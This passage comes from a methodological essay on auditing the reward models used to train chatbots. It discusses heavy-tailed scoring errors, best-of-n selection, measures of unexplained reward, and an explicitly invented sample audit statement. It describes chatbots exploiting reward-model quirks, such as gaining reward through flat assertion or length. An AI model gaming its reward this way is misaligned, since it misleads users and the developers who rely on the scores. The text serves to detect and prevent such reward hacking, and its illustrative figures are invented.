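Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They used one of the models to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring token strings and found none with an extreme reward. These results are encouraging, but 16,000 samples will usually miss a feature that occurs once in 100,000 responses, and the search did not cover all possible strings.

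Light tails are not enough if the remainder depends on the named concepts. If the remainder varies most among responses that are poor in every named respect, those responses will get most of the extreme scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for normal errors and shows that best-of-n can then do worse than picking at random. The auditor can check for this dependence by plotting the size of the remainder against the score that the concepts predict.

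Gui and colleagues also looked for real failures by testing 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task, responses in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. For one reward model, accuracy peaked when it chose between two responses and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Three others did worse with any selection than with none. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting the number of responses to choose from would help almost as well as a statistic designed for the tail, so a whole-population measure can still be useful. But tests with 32 responses can't rule out failures when selecting from 1,000.

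### Auditing the responses that selection favours

The auditor should therefore sample the kinds of responses the chatbot is likely to give after further training, as well as those it gives now. Best-of-n can approximate them with little compute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a second reward model as the standard of true quality, found a similar relationship between the two reward models' scores whether the chatbot changed through best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The approximation is incomplete because best-of-n can return only responses the current chatbot already writes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of Kwa and colleagues' problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, so training could cause failures that best-of-n does not reveal.

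R² is a poor measure for responses selected for high reward. Their rewards vary less, so R² falls even if the explanation is as good as before. If rewards are normally distributed and R² is 0.75 on ordinary responses, it falls to about 0.36 among the best of 100. A better measure is the share of the reward gain from selection that the concepts fail to predict, using weights fitted on ordinary responses. With normally distributed rewards, this share equals the remainder. If the remainder is 10% but the concepts fail to predict 30% of the gain, the concept list is missing something that affects reward in the tail.

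An auditor can find out what the remainder is most directly by reading the pairs with the largest unexplained margins. If a feature worth 10 points is in the sample, it will be near the top of that list, even if the auditor hadn't thought of it beforehand. The auditor can then confirm it by editing.

The audit also goes out of date as the chatbot changes. *BiasReducer* ranks its attributes separately for each dataset, by how strongly each varies with the reward and how much correcting for it would change the scores. The ranking needs no human labels, so an auditor could repeat it at every stage of training, but it covers only attributes already on the list. Fixing one preference can expose others, because a chatbot that can no longer gain reward from flat assertion will turn to other behaviors that raise the reward. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* describes the equivalent in software,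 where removing one defect lets users reach parts of a program they could not reach before.

### Scores, activations and training data

An auditor who has only the scores can make every statement described so far, edit responses, and run best-of-n, but can't tell how much of the remainder is scoring error.

With activations and the final layer's weights, an auditor can split each margin exactly, as described earlier. The split works for a single response, so an auditor can apply it to the highest-scoring response in 1,000, where a regression has too few examples to learn from. Activations also allow corrections. Fein and colleagues tested their correction for length on new prompts with 64 responses each, and it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. But neither the split nor the correction shows what the chatbot will write next.

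Training data helps an auditor trace where a preference came from. The auditor can count how often the chosen responses contain a suspicious feature, remove those pairs, retrain, and see whether the preference disappears. They can also plant a preference by changing some of the labels, which is closer to how preferences arise naturally than adding points to the score. The auditor still has to test the reward model to confirm any pattern found in the data.

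An auditor who wants to explain a finished reward model should ask for activations before training data. If the developer plans to retrain the model, the auditor should ask for training data first. An auditor with either one still needs samples from the current chatbot, as does an auditor who has only the reward model's scores.

### Whether the bounds are worth reporting

One objection is that such statements may do more harm than good. Several depend on quantities that nobody can check, such as the strength of an omitted variable or the independence of two searches. Readers tend to remember "95% confidence" and forget the condition attached to it. Theodoro's simulations support the objection, since the intervals stayed narrow even though they missed the true value four times out of five.

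These statements are better kept separate than combined into one grade, because they rest on different requirements. The disagreement rate needs only honest sampling, a robustness value needs a judgement about what is plausible, and a capture-recapture estimate needs an assumption that is probably false. Theodoro addresses this with six conditions that a reviewer checks against the system's design rather than against the estimate. An auditor could similarly record, for example, whether two searches used the same language model, and should withhold the estimate if they did.

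Testing the chatbot is a better way to decide whether to release it than auditing its reward model, because users talk to the chatbot and never see the reward model. The size of the remainder also doesn't measure harm. The unexplained part of the reward may vary for a good reason, such as accuracy, and a fully explained reward may still depend on a concept that can be harmful, such as agreement with the user.

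Tests of the chatbot come after training and don't identify causes, as OpenAI found with the goblins. They also have the same sampling limits. After 300 harmless conversations, the rate of harmful ones could still be 1%, which is 10,000 a day for a service with a million daily conversations. Auditing the reward model lets the developer fix problems before training the chatbot, and gives testers a list of behaviours to look for.

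### A sample audit statement

The following statement is invented. It uses the first version of the running example, with the confident register off the list.

> This audit covers one reward model and one version of a chatbot. The auditor drew 3,000 user prompts at random, had the chatbot write two responses to each, and fitted the concept weights on 10,000 other pairs, with access only to scores. The explanation and the reward model ranked the two responses differently in 501 of the 3,000 pairs, or 16.7% (95% interval: 15.4% to 18.0%). The three concepts left 25% of the variance in margins unexplained (23% to 27%), some of which may be scoring error. The weights are 0.7 for length, 0.5 for source-citing and 0.1 for politeness. Unlisted features could reduce these weights to zero only if they explained 66% of the variation in length, 50% in source-citing or 4% in politeness, respectively.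 The auditor considers 4% plausible, and so does not vouch for the sign of the politeness weight. Adding and removing citations gave an effect of 0.5, in line with the regression. The search for unlisted preferences found 17 of 20 planted ones (62% to 97%), but natural ones may be harder to find. The auditor ran two searches but does not estimate how many preferences both missed, because both used the same language model. The auditor then had the chatbot write 100 responses to each of 500 prompts. The highest-scoring response beat the average by 1.77 points, of which the three concepts predicted 1.33. The remaining 0.44 points are 25% of the gain, the same share as in ordinary pairs, so there is no sign of a heavy tail in selections of this size. In 71 of the 100 pairs with the largest unexplained margins, the preferred response made a flat assertion where the other hedged, so the auditor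 recommends adding confidence to the list and repeating the analysis. These figures do not limit the harm that could result from training on this reward model. They stop applying when the developer changes the reward model, or when training has raised the chatbot's average reward by 1.77 points, because the auditor has not sampled responses beyond that level.
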